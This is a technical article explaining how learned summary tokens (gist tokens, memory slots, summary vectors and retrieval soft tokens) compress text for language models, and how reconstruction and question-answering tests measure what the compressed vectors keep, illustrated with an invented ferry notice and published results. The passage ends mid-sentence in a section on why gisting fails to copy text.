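# What Learned Summary Tokens Retain: Gist Tokens, Memory Slots, Summary Vectors and Retrieval Soft Tokens

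## How a model replaces text with a few trained vectors

A language model normally works from all the text a user supplies. Researchers can also train a model to compress a long text into a few vectors, which are fixed-length lists of numbers, and then answer questions or continue writing from those vectors alone. A summary slot is a position whose vector or vectors replace a longer stretch of text. Slots save memory and time, and they let a model handle documents that would otherwise be too long. They also lose some of the information in the text. Researchers need experiments to find out what is missing, because nobody can tell whether a date has been kept by looking at a list of 4,096 numbers.

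Terminology in this field is inconsistent. Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) introduced "gist token" for one particular design in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, but Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use it for nearly every design in *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*. The narrow sense is more useful for comparing designs, and "summary slot" can serve as the general term.

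### From words to the KV cache

Take an invented notice:

> The ferry to Inverie leaves Mallaig at 7.40 on Tuesdays. Moira Baird, the skipper, carries at most 31 passengers and keeps one seat free for a goose.

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the notice into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Common words usually make one token each and rare names make two or three, so the notice has roughly 40 tokens, and we will use 40 as the exact count. The model has a table with one vector for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's input vector or embedding. In LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with about 7 billion trained weights, an input vector has 4,096 numbers.

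These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaMA-7B. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer has an attention step that moves information between positions and a small network that processes each position separately. The vector at a position after any layer is its hidden state. After the last layer it is the output vector, which the model normally uses to calculate probabilities for the next token. Hidden states have the same length as input vectors, so an output vector can be fed back in as if it were a word. Several compression methods depend on this.

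In the attention step the layer computes three vectors from each hidden state: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at the other positions, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and sums the values in those proportions. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) gives the standard form, in which the weight of position i for position t is

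aₜᵢ = softmaxᵢ(qₜ · kᵢ / √d + Mₜᵢ)

with d the length of a key. Suppose a user asks after the notice when the ferry leaves. If the query at the end of the question matches the keys at "7.40" well, the values from those positions dominate the sum, and the time reaches the place where the model needs it.

The attention mask, M, is 0 where attention is allowed and minus infinity where it is not, which makes the attention weight there exactly zero. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the mask in an ordinary language model blocks all later positions, so that the model cannot use the token it has to predict. An engineer can also block some earlier positions.

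A model writes one token at a time, and the keys and values of past tokens do not change, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of computing them again. Mu and colleagues calculate that LLaMA-7B's cache takes 1.05 MB per token: 4 bytes per number × 2 for keys and values × 32 layers × 32 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) × 128 numbers per head. At that rate, the ferry notice takes up 42 MB. For Llama3-8B, a later model, Deng and colleagues note that the cache for a 128,000-token text can need as much memory as the model's weights.

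At modest lengths, the cache strains memory more than computation. Mu and colleagues calculate that one step of LLaMA-7B takes only about 10% more arithmetic with a cache of 2,000 tokens than with no cache. With very long texts, both memory and computation become a problem, and developers now build compression into released models. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model that merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens, among other changes, and at a million tokens needs a cache 10% the size of its predecessor's.

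### Writing to the slots and reading from them

The compressor is the model that produces the slots. In most designs, it receives the notice together with some added tokens that don't represent any text, for example ten at the end. At every layer, these ten positions can attend to all 40 tokens of the notice, so their hidden states depend on its contents. The software then keeps either the output vectors from those ten positions or their keys and values from every layer.

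Then either the mask hides the notice from all later tokens, or the software leaves it out of the next input. The reader, which may be the same model or a different one, receives the ten slots and a question in ordinary text, such as how many passengers the ferry takes, and must answer from those. *Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes the same two stages, in which a few special tokens attend to the full input and the model then generates new tokens from the special tokens alone.

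The compression ratio is the number of original tokens divided by the number of slots that replace them, so ten slots for 40 tokens is a ratio of 4 to 1. *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model* (Ge, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the same ratio, compressing a text of 512 tokens (2,572 characters) into 128 slots. Other designs compress much more. *Adapting Language Models to Compress Contexts* (Chevalier, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) compresses 2,048 tokens into 50 vectors, or about 41 to 1. At that ratio, the whole ferry notice would fit into a single vector. *xRAG* (2024) replaces passages that average 175 tokens with one vector each.

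The compression ratio counts only positions, so it can be misleading. A slot that keeps keys and values at all 32 layers of LLaMA-7B stores 262,144 numbers, while a slot that keeps one input vector stores 4,096, a sixty-fourth as many, yet both count as one slot. This difference matters only for storage between uses, because the reader model computes keys and values at every layer when it processes an input vector, and the two slots then take up the same space in its cache. *500xCompressor* (2024) passes on keys and values instead of output vectors but otherwise keeps the design of Ge and colleagues, and it attempts ratios of up to 480 to 1.

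The compressor learns what to store through training, without anyone specifying which facts to keep. The reader produces text from the slots, and the training program checks how much probability it gave to the correct tokens. The program then works backwards through the reader and the slots, adjusting the compressor's weights to raise that probability. Broadly, a detail gets into the slots because it helped to predict some token during training. If predicting the training text never depended on odd details like the goose, training did little to make the compressor keep them, though some may survive by accident.

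Some designs also train the reader, while others freeze it, which means training doesn't change its weights. A frozen reader keeps all its other abilities and takes the slots like any other input. The drawback is that only the compressor can adapt, so it must learn to produce vectors that a model trained only on words can use.

It is still unclear how much freezing the reader hurts performance. In *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale*, Li, McLeish and colleagues (2026) trained compressors of 0.6 billion weights with readers of 4 billion, using nearly 400 billion tokens for each pair, and they report that frozen readers did substantially worse in early experiments. But in *LatentPress*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept the reader frozen and trained only an adapter, at most about 0.25% of the reader's size. On questions about long documents, their system matched or beat the same reader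 given the raw text at compression ratios from 4:1 to 8:1, but did worse at 16:1. Both findings may well be right, because the *LatentPress* compressors were trained on the same kind of material as the test, whereas Li and colleagues wanted one compressor for every kind of text.

### The four trained kinds

Mu and colleagues shorten instructions by putting one or more new tokens, called gist tokens, after a prompt and changing the attention mask so that later tokens can attend to the gist tokens but not to the prompt.

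Memory slots come from the in-context autoencoder (ICAE) of Ge and colleagues. Its compressor learns to create vectors that an unmodified model can use to reconstruct the original text.

Summary vectors come from AutoCompressors, which Chevalier and colleagues made by adapting Meta's open model families OPT and Llama-2 to long documents. An AutoCompressor processes a document one segment at a time and passes each segment's summary vectors to all later segments.

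Retrieval soft tokens are used in retrieval-augmented generation, where a search program finds a passage relevant to the question and adds it to the model's input. The search program already stores a vector for every passage, which it uses to match passages to questions. *xRAG* converts the retrieved passage's vector into an input vector and gives it to the model in place of the passage's words.

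In the table below, LoRA is a method that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights alone.

| Kind | What the software stores | What training changes | What the objective rewards | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gist token | Keys and values at every layer | The whole model, including the new token's embedding | The right response to an instruction | The same retrained model |
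| Memory slot | One output vector per slot, for use as an input vector | LoRA matrices in the compressor and the embeddings of the added tokens | Reproducing the text and continuing it, then responding to prompts about it | The original model, frozen |
| Summary vector | One output vector per slot, for use as an input vector | The whole model (OPT), or LoRA matrices and the embeddings of the added tokens (Llama-2) | Predicting each next token, with earlier segments available only as vectors | The same adapted model |
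| Retrieval soft token | One vector per passage, which a projector turns into an input vector | The projector, a two-layer network | Reproducing the passage, then answering as the model would with the full text | The original model, frozen |

The original, unadapted model cannot use gist tokens or summary vectors, as the 2024 survey notes, but it can take memory slots and retrieval soft tokens directly as input. Updating that model still requires retraining the compressor that produces them.

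The objective column probably matters more for what survives. In ICAE's first stage of training, the goose in the ferry notice would matter at least as much as the ferry, because the model has to reproduce every token and an unexpected one is hard to guess without help from the slots. In an AutoCompressor, the goose is worth keeping only if it helps to predict a later segment, and in most documents it would not. A gist token has to support the right response, which much of the wording in a typical instruction does not affect. *xRAG* also trains on reproducing the passage in its first stage, but it starts from a vector made by a frozen search model that was trained to match passages with questions, and the projector cannot restore what that model left out. These points are inferred from the training set-ups, not measured.

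### Slots and full stops

The ferry notice already contains separator tokens, which are ordinary tokens such as full stops, commas and line breaks that divide up a text. The full stop after "Tuesdays" can attend to the whole stretch of text it ends and leaves keys and values in the cache, so it resembles an added summary slot.

A trained slot differs from a full stop in how it is trained. During ordinary next-token prediction, the words before the full stop stay visible, so a later position that needs the departure time can attend directly to "7.40", and the full stop doesn't have to carry a copy. With a trained slot, the reader can get information from the hidden text only through the slot, and training penalises omissions that hurt its objective.

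In *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report*, the OneRec Team (2026) add a learned summary token at the end of every chunk of text, with eight tokens to a chunk in the version they test most prominently. The summary token can attend only to its own chunk, and it often falls about where a comma or full stop might have been. In the layers that use this scheme, later text tokens can reach a distant chunk only through its summary token. The summary token is a memory slot because the model is trained under this restriction, not because of where the token sits. Separators may still gather information about the preceding text without such a restriction, but experiments on ordinary models would have to test whether they do.

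### What a reader might still recover

A model could recover several things from the slots for the ferry notice: the topic (a ferry timetable), the exact wording, the two numbers that matter (7.40 and 31), the name Moira Baird, and the goose, which no one would guess from the rest. A system might keep some of these and lose others. For example, it might correctly report that the ferry goes to Inverie but give the wrong time. *ReconSpan* (2026), which trains readers for its own compressed vectors, therefore tests those readers' access to meaning, wording and retrieval separately.

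When a reader cannot recover a detail, the slots may have had no room for it, the training objective may not have rewarded the compressor for keeping it, or the vectors may contain it in a form the reader cannot use. Evaluating a summary slot therefore means finding out which properties of the text a reader can recover and which of these causes explains why it cannot recover the rest.

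## How reconstruction and question-answering tests measure what was kept

Researchers mainly use two kinds of test to find out what a slot has kept. In a reconstruction probe, they ask a reader to reproduce the original text from its slots. In a question-answering probe, they hide the text and ask for a single fact from it. Both tests need a score, and the common scores can disagree badly about the same output. Take a line from an invented ferry log:

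> On 4 May Moira Baird carried 31 passengers to Inverie.

It has ten words, counted here as ten tokens, and four details to check: a date, a name, a number and a place.

### Scoring a reconstruction

Here are three possible reconstructions, scored without regard to capitals or the full stop.

| Reconstruction | Token accuracy | BLEU | ICAE exact match | Details kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On 4 May Moira Baird carried 13 passengers to Inverie | 90% | 66 | 0.6 | 3 of 4 |
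| In 4 May Moira Baird carried 31 passengers to Inverie | 90% | 88 | 0 | 4 of 4 |
| Moira Baird took 13 people to Inverie on 4 May | 0% | 0 | 0 | 3 of 4 |

Token accuracy is the share of positions that hold the right token. The first two reconstructions both score 90%, although one gets the number of passengers wrong and the other has only a grammatical error. Tokens also count only in their original positions, so a reader that dropped the first word and copied the other nine perfectly would score 0%.

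BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts matching runs of words. In the first reconstruction, 9 of the 10 single words match the original, as do 7 of the 9 pairs, 5 of the 8 runs of three and 3 of the 7 runs of four. BLEU is the geometric mean of those four fractions, about 0.66, which people usually multiply by 100. BLEU also penalizes output that is too short, and researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set. The paraphrase in the last row has no matching run of four, so it scores zero unless the software smooths the counts.

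BLEU also doesn't weight words by importance. *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (2020) reports that, in a test on image captions, leaving out the word "a" cut BLEU by 53.8%, while replacing "people" lowered it by less than 0.4 points, because "a" is so common. Most names and numbers are rare, so a system could get many of them wrong and still have a high BLEU score.

The exact-match score that Ge and colleagues use for ICAE is the number of tokens reproduced before the first error, divided by the length of the text. If the first 256 tokens of a 512-token text are right and the next one is wrong, the score is 0.5, whatever follows. An early error therefore gives a low score even if most of the text is restored well. For example, Ge and colleagues print a restoration of a roughly 200-word abstract in which the reader left out the third word, "language", and then followed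 the original closely for several sentences. It would score about 0.01. Elsewhere, "exact match" usually means that a short answer is identical to the correct one after software has standardized details such as capitalization.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, set out to give credit for paraphrase. Their program runs both texts through a language model to get a vector for each token, then compares tokens by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. It pairs each token of the original with the most similar token of the reconstruction and averages the similarities. This gives the recall:

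R = (1/k) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

where the xᵢ are the vectors of the original's k tokens and the yⱼ are those of the reconstruction. Matching in the other direction gives the precision, and the usual BERTScore, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two.

The paraphrase about Moira Baird should do well here, because "took" is close to "carried" and "people" to "passengers". But "13" is also close to "31". If their similarity were 0.9 (an invented figure), the wrong number would lower recall by only 0.01 for a ten-word sentence and 0.001 for a hundred-word passage. The reader could therefore score well with a fluent sentence that has nearly the right meaning but the wrong number.

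In a real text from *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" raised BERTScore by 0.28%. This is close to a worst case, because it came from a deliberate search for changes that the metric scores wrongly, and general rules based on such changes worked on only some of the texts. *DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) tested metrics more systematically. It introduced one error at a time, from 35 types, into good translations and checked whether 14 metrics scored the damaged version lower. Metrics built on language models, such as BERTScore, did much better than those that count matching words. However, metrics sometimes failed to separate a wrong number from a trivial error such as missing punctuation. BERTScore will therefore probably fall a little when a number is wrong, but a high average is poor evidence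 that the numbers were kept.

Raw BERTScores are also easy to misread because they fall in a narrow range. Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the average score b of a million random sentence pairs and rescaling each raw score R to (R − b)/(1 − b). If b were 0.8, a seemingly high score of 0.85 would become 0.25.

A more direct approach is to look for specific details. Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs*, used software to mark the entities in a text, such as people, places, dates and numbers, and counted how many appeared unchanged in the reconstruction. In one of their examples, the reader changed the date of a wedding from May 1983 to May 1985 and described the groom, a composer, as a lyricist as well. Entity matching can detect the wrong year but not the added occupation, because it only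 checks whether entities from the original are missing.

Entity matching can also be too strict, since it would count "thirty-one" as a loss. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) found that BERTScore handles numbers written as words well, but that most metrics fail to detect when a name is dropped from text generated from data. Łajewska and colleagues measured grounding to catch additions like the lyricist in a reader's answers and summaries. A language model splits the output into separate claims and judges whether the source text supports each one.

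### Teacher forcing and free generation

The way the reader produces the text affects all these scores. Under teacher forcing, the reader predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens. If it predicts "13" after "carried" when the correct token is "31", the prediction counts as an error, but the reader uses "31" to predict the next token. In free generation, the reader continues from its own "13".

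Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, used teacher forcing to measure how much text a single vector can hold. They set the threshold for successful recovery at 99% of tokens. That sounds like a near-perfect copy, but errors add up over a long text. If each token has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance of a perfect text of n tokens is 0.99ⁿ:

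- for 100 tokens, 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or about 37%;
- for 500 tokens, 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007, or less than 1%.

For an even chance of a perfect 500-token text, the accuracy per token would have to be about 99.86%.

Real errors are rarely independent, and very different results can have the same average accuracy. A reader that garbles one text in a hundred and copies the rest perfectly also has 99% accuracy, and most users would never notice. Another reader with the same accuracy could go wrong near the beginning of every text. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found this second pattern in vectors like those of Kuratov and colleagues. Accuracy was about 99% under teacher forcing but less than 1% in free generation, because the errors fell almost entirely on the first two tokens.

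Teacher forcing can also give away the answer. If the ferry log mentions the 31 passengers again two lines later, the software has already given the reader the number, and the reader can copy it. Free generation can instead understate what the slot holds, because one early mistake can cause further errors even when the slot contains everything that follows. Teacher forcing is a reasonable way to test whether the slot helps with a particular token, but free generation is the better test of whether a user would get the text back.

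### Information gain

A reader can get many tokens right with no slot at all. After "carried 31", "passengers" is an easy guess, and "to" is not hard either. Token accuracy counts these guesses in the slot's favour. Information gain, as Kuratov and colleagues define it, removes them by comparing the reader's loss with and without the slot. The loss on a text is

H = −Σᵢ log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the reader gives to the correct token after seeing the correct earlier ones. With the slot available, p also depends on the slot. The information gain is then

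gain = H(without the slot) − H(with the slot)

The logarithm to base 2 gives the result in bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/256 costs eight. (Many papers report perplexity instead, which turns the average loss per token back into a number of equally likely choices. An average loss of three bits is a perplexity of 8.)

Suppose the reader gives "31" a probability of 1/256 without the slot and 1/2 with it. The loss on that token falls from eight bits to one, so the slot has supplied seven bits. If "passengers" already had a probability of 1/2 without the slot, the slot can add at most one bit, even if it makes the word certain. The gain therefore measures what the slot adds beyond what the reader can already predict from general knowledge of language and the world. Kuratov and colleagues also report a simpler measure, token gain, which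 is the number of tokens predicted correctly with the slot minus the number predicted correctly without it.

The total doesn't show which details the slot kept. Eight bits could come from one number that the reader couldn't have guessed, or from 0.4 bits on each of 20 words because the slot conveys the topic. Researchers who care about names and numbers have to calculate the gain on those tokens separately. The gain also depends on how a model divides text into tokens, and Kuratov and colleagues warn against comparing it across vocabularies. It is calculated with the correct earlier tokens supplied, as in teacher forcing, so a large gain doesn't guarantee that free generation will work.

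### What a right answer shows

Suppose the test is the question "How many passengers did Moira Baird carry on 4 May?" If the reader answers "31", the number has probably survived in a form that this reader can use. The answer is not evidence that the name or the date survived, because the question supplied both.

A correct answer may not be evidence about the slot. A reader asked where the ferry from Mallaig goes could answer "Inverie" because a real ferry runs between the two and the reader already knew about it. A slot's score therefore means little on its own, so researchers also ask the same questions with no context, to measure what the reader already knows, and with the full text, to measure how well it does when nothing is missing.

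Łajewska and colleagues report results for Mistral-7B, an open model, with no document, with the single-vector slot of *xRAG* and with the full text. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the model got 59.0%, 69.1% and 77.3% right, respectively, so the slot provided a little over half of the document's benefit. On HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents, the scores were 27.6%, 29.7% and 66.4%, so the slot provided only about a twentieth of the benefit.

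The results on QuAC, a set of conversations about Wikipedia articles, show how misleading a score can be on its own. The slot got a BERTScore of 0.838, only 4% below the 0.869 for the full text. But the model scored 0.834 with no document, so the slot hardly helped.

Another way to rule out prior knowledge is to use text that the reader can't have seen or can't predict. Kuratov and colleagues compared old books, which their models might have memorised, with fan fiction published after the models came out. They also used random sequences drawn from a list of 100,000 words. When a reader reproduces random words, nearly all of the information must have come from the slot. (A long word may take up several tokens, and the reader can partly guess its ending, so Kuratov and colleagues note that their random texts may slightly overstate capacity.)

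Failure on random text is harder to interpret. Ge and colleagues made one kind of nonsense by adding 1 to each token's number in the vocabulary, which scrambles the meaning but keeps the pattern of repetitions, and ICAE restored it very badly. The slots may have been too small for text with so little predictable structure, or ICAE's compressor, which was trained on ordinary text, may never have learned to handle nonsense. Kuratov and colleagues avoid the second problem by adjusting the vector separately for each text instead of training a compressor.

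Invented facts are often more useful than random text, since the rest of the document can stay normal. Deng and colleagues inserted sentences giving someone's "special food" or special 8-digit number, then asked for it. A blind guess at the number has a one in a hundred million chance of being right. The person was either the subject of the document or an unrelated "Mr. Tree", which also let them test whether unexpected details are easier to lose. In another test, they asked for a 32-digit identifier and scored the first few digits separately from the whole, which shows whether a model finds the right identifier but gets later digits wrong.

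Researchers can also change the names in existing passages. *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (2021) did this with models that were given the full passage, and the models' scores still fell, most on TriviaQA. Some of the drop on a renamed test is therefore not caused by compression, so anyone using this control has to repeat the full-text test with the new names.

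### What a wrong answer shows

A wrong answer can mean either that the slot lost the information or that the reader failed to use it. Testing the reader on the full text only partly separates these causes. If the reader fails there too, the question is too hard for it, and the error isn't evidence about compression. If it succeeds, it may still be unable to read slots, which are a different kind of input from words.

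Giving the same gist tokens to different decoders can help show whether a reconstruction failure comes from the tokens or the decoder. Deng and colleagues trained two decoders to recover text from the same kind of gist tokens, one with a single transformer layer and the other a full Llama3-8B. The larger one recovered more, so some of the small decoder's failures came from its own limits. But the larger decoder may be better at extracting information from the tokens, or it may just be better at predicting English text without them. Measuring each decoder's accuracy without the tokens would help separate these explanations, and information gain already includes this comparison.

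The reader's training matters as well as its size. Łajewska and colleagues tested *xRAG* by prompting the frozen reader to restate or expand the passage behind a slot. They found that different prompts produced very different reconstructions, and they advise against relying on a single one. A name missing under one prompt may appear under another, so its absence from one reconstruction doesn't show that the slot lost it. The problem is worse with gist tokens, because a model trained only to follow an instruction may never have learned to recite it.

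In the same study, Łajewska and colleagues retrained the projector, the small network between *xRAG*'s search model and its reader, without changing either model. They trained it on single sentences and then on passages with one vector per sentence. With one vector per sentence, the share of entities that the reader could reproduce rose from 13% to 50%. Many of the names and numbers missing in the first test must therefore have already been in the search model's vectors, but the original projector did not pass them on in a form the reader could use.

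A decoder trained to reconstruct text from a particular kind of slot can learn how those slots store information, so if it can't recover a detail of a new text, the detail is more likely to be missing. This isn't proof, because a larger decoder or longer training might recover it, and Deng and colleagues report their decoders' results after only 2,000 training steps. A trained decoder can also recover details that the actual system's model can't use when it reads the slots, so that model's results matter more to someone deciding whether to rely on the system.

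## Gist tokens: keeping what an instruction asks for

Mu and colleagues designed gist tokens for prompts that an application sends to a model repeatedly, such as a chatbot's instructions to keep its answers short. A developer could instead train a copy of the model to behave as if the prompt were always there, but each new prompt would need its own training run. Gisting needs only one training run, after which the model can compress an instruction it has never seen by reading it once.

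### How training rewards the right response

Each training example has an instruction t ("Translate this to French"), an optional input x ("The cat") and a response y ("Le chat"). The gist tokens go between the instruction and the input. A change to the attention mask, about ten lines of code, hides the instruction from both the input and the response.

Mu and colleagues describe the aim as a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another:

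L = Eₜ,ₓ [ D_KL( p_LM(y | t, x) ‖ p_G(y | G(t), x) ) ]

G(t) stands for the keys and values at the gist positions after the model has read t. The original model, p_LM, gives each possible response a probability based on the full instruction, and the gist model, p_G, does the same based on G(t). E is the average over a large collection of instructions and their inputs. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the gist model's probabilities q are from the original model's probabilities p:

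D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log₂( p(y) / q(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Suppose the original model gives "Le chat" a probability of 0.9 and "La chatte" 0.1. If the gist model gives the same probabilities, the divergence is zero. If it gives 0.5 to each, the divergence is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2, or about 0.53 bits.

The formula compares only responses. If the original model responds to "Translate this to French" and "Put the following into French" in the same way for every input, the gist model can store the same keys and values for both without penalty, and nobody could then tell from them which instruction the user wrote. Exact wording is worth storing only when the response depends on it, such as when the response must repeat a phrase from the instruction.

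Mu and colleagues used the ordinary next-token loss instead of calculating the divergence. They computed this loss on responses that two versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model, had written to the full instructions. Averaged over many such responses, the loss differs from the divergence between GPT-3 and the gist model only by a constant that doesn't depend on the gist model, so minimizing either one trains the gist model to imitate GPT-3.

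### What one token kept

Mu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B and FLAN-T5-XXL on Alpaca+, a dataset of 130,321 examples with 104,664 different instructions. FLAN-T5-XXL is a Google model with 11 billion weights and separate parts for reading the prompt and writing the response. Mu and colleagues made versions of both models with 1, 2, 5 and 10 gist tokens and tested them on 1,000 training instructions with new inputs, 1,000 new instructions of the same kind, and 252 instructions written by people. Instructions average about 20 tokens in the training data and about 26 in the human-written set, so a single gist token compresses them by a factor of up to 26.

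For an upper limit, they trained a model with the usual mask, which could see the whole instruction. For a lower limit, they trained one without the instruction. They also tried replacing each instruction with its most distinctive word, so that "Write a letter to your boss asking for an increase in salary" became "salary". (To match the length of one gist token, they kept only the first token of that word.)

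The table gives their results in ROUGE-L, which scores a response by the longest sequence of words it shares, in order, with a reference response.

| Model and test instructions | Full instruction | One gist token | One keyword | No instruction | Benefit kept by the gist token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, seen in training | 58.0 | 57.8 | 38.1 | 31.5 | 99% |
| LLaMA-7B, new | 48.1 | 46.6 | 34.0 | 31.4 | 91% |
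| LLaMA-7B, human-written | 27.0 | 23.9 | 16.5 | 14.4 | 75% |
| FLAN-T5-XXL, seen in training | 50.6 | 48.9 | 32.0 | 25.5 | 93% |
| FLAN-T5-XXL, new | 45.7 | 43.8 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 89% |
| FLAN-T5-XXL, human-written | 23.9 | 21.7 | 13.5 | 12.4 | 81% |

A model can score some points without the instruction, often because the input makes the task fairly obvious, so the last column subtracts that score from both the gist score and the full-instruction score before dividing the first by the second. For LLaMA-7B on human-written instructions, this gives (23.9 − 14.4) / (27.0 − 14.4), or 75%. The gist tokens therefore lose a quarter of the instruction's benefit, although the raw scores differ by only about three points.

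The near-perfect score on seen instructions is the weakest evidence about compression. LLaMA-7B went through the training data about three times, so its weights could hold much of what each instruction requires. The gist token mainly had to identify one of 104,664 instructions, and 17 bits are enough for that.

The gist version of LLaMA-7B did better with human judges than on ROUGE-L. Three people compared responses to 100 of the human-written instructions, and the gist version won 52.3% of the comparisons with the full-instruction version (95% confidence interval 46.1% to 58.4%). For FLAN-T5-XXL, the gist version won only 40.6% (34.6% to 46.8%), so the judges clearly preferred the uncompressed version. Mu and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the gist mask disrupts FLAN-T5 more because its encoder normally lets tokens attend in both directions, while LLaMA's tokens attend only to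 earlier ones.

The gist version can win one of these comparisons without having kept everything in the instruction. When asked for a vegan dessert recipe, LLaMA-7B with the full instruction answered only "Chocolate-coffee Tiramisu", while the gist version gave a recipe for vegan coconut macaroons. All three judges preferred the macaroons. There was no separate input, so "vegan" and "dessert" must have come through the gist token, but the gist version won largely because the other response was so poor. A stricter test is how often the two versions gave identical responses, which was nearly half the time on seen instructions, 20–25% on new ones and about 10% on human-written ones. Many of the differences could be harmless changes of wording, though.

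One gist token did about as well as two, five or ten. LLaMA-7B sometimes did worse with ten, perhaps because the extra capacity let it overfit.

### "Culture" instead of "Arts & Culture"

One human-written instruction is to classify a news headline as News & Buzz, Travel, Style, Arts & Culture, Politics, Tech, or Science & Health. For a headline about a Banksy exhibition, FLAN-T5-XXL correctly answered "Arts & Culture" when given the full instruction, but answered "Culture" when given one gist token instead.

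The gist token kept most of the instruction's meaning. With no instruction, the model repeated the headline with a different adjective, so the requirement to name a category must have come from the gist token. A person would understand "Culture", but a program that sorts headlines by exact label would reject it.

The objective gives the model little reason to keep such a label. Suppose that one training instruction in a thousand has a list like this, and that losing a label costs ten bits on one headline in seven. The average loss then rises by only about 0.0014 bits. (These figures are invented, but the reward for storing a rarely needed phrase is bound to be small.)

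Mu and colleagues give the headline as an example of a type of failure, and a single example can't show why the label was lost or how often this happens. FLAN-T5's gist token may have contained the word "Arts" in a form that the model failed to use. LLaMA-7B compressed the same instruction into one gist token and answered "Arts & Culture", which suggests that one token can be enough. This is weak evidence, because "Arts & Culture" is a common newspaper heading, and a model that knew only that it had to categorise a headline might have guessed it. A proper test would use hundreds of lists with arbitrary labels, and compare how often the model gives the exact label when it has the gist token and when it has the full instruction.

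Missing details don't explain some of the gist models' other mistakes. When asked for an automatic table of contents in the typesetting language LaTeX, the gist version of LLaMA-7B repeated the heading "The Basics" for hundreds of tokens. The gist version of FLAN-T5 wrote a Twitter biography in the third person, although the request for the first person was in the input, which the model could still access.

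### Longer texts

An instruction usually asks for one task with a few conditions, whereas a question about a document could be about any fact in it. Petrov, Sandler and colleagues (2025) tested gisting on both kinds of text in *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting*. They trained Gemma2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, separately on Alpaca+ instructions and on five sets of questions about passages. They fixed the compression ratio, so a longer text got more gist tokens. To grade each answer, they used another model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and gave it the full text.

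The table gives the percentage of wrong answers. Averaging and GistPool are alternatives to ordinary gisting.

| Dataset | Average tokens compressed | Full text | No text | Gist, 1:1 | Gist, 10:1 | Averaging, 10:1 | GistPool, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca+ | 20 | 38.0 | 93.6 | 33.4 | 36.8 | 43.4 | 40.3 |
| SQuAD | 163 | 5.6 | 73.2 | 15.4 | 28.0 | 17.6 | 13.6 |
| DROP | 305 | 19.8 | 68.4 | 58.0 | 55.6 | 42.6 | 34.2 |
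| RACE | 350 | 8.8 | 36.6 | 35.6 | 30.4 | 18.0 | 12.2 |
| NarrativeQA | 732 | 10.4 | 83.2 | 33.0 | 44.8 | 25.8 | 16.4 |
| FairytaleQA | 3,475 | 28.2 | 73.6 | 73.6 | 70.8 | 58.0 | 58.2 |

Gisting worked on the short instructions, as it had for Mu and colleagues. It even beat the full text on Alpaca+, so differences of a few points probably mean little. It did much worse on the passages, and on FairytaleQA the model did about as poorly as it would have without the story.

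The 1:1 results are the most surprising. With one gist token for every token of text, the model only has to copy, and the gist positions have room for as many keys and values as the text itself. Lack of room therefore can't explain why the error rate on DROP was 58.0%, compared with 19.8% for the full text.

Averaging is much simpler. At 10:1, it replaces the stored activations of each group of ten neighbouring tokens with their average. The model still learns to answer questions from the averages, but the compression itself isn't learned. At 1:1, the method leaves the text unchanged. At 10:1, it gave fewer wrong answers than gisting on all five sets of passages, even though an average doesn't record which of the ten tokens came first.

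Other researchers have found that averaging works well for slots that the reader receives as input vectors. Feldman and Artzi (2025), in *No Mean Feat*, compared it with added compression tokens on six models. On Qwen3-8B at 16:1, word overlap with the correct answers was 63.9 for averaging, 56.2 for added tokens, 74.3 for the full text and 23.1 for no text. At 128:1 the two methods scored almost the same, and on the smaller Llama3.2-1B the added tokens scored higher. However, the model that produced the averages could attend in both directions and the one with added tokens couldn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. Li and colleagues varied these choices separately in small models they trained from scratch at 16:1. Averaging matched or beat added tokens there too, but attending only backwards gave a lower loss than attending in both directions.

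### Why gisting failed to copy

Petrov and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor 1:1 results. One is that gisting makes information from the text reach the question a layer late. Normally the question can attend in each layer to what the previous layer produced for the text. With gisting, the model first needs a layer to copy that information to the gist positions. Moving the gist activations down a layer removes the delay, but it only reduced errors on DROP from 58.0% to 57.2%.

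Another explanation is that the same weights have to both compress the text and answer the questions. Giving the compressor its own weights, in addition to removing the delay, cut errors on DROP to 39.0%. This supports the explanation, but Petrov and colleagues also trained the new weights at a learning rate ten times higher, which may account for some of the improvement.

They also argue that attention can't focus well enough. A gist token at the end of a long text has to find its own few words among all the others. To copy position i, its attention score for that position must be higher than its score for every other position j by some margin Δ:

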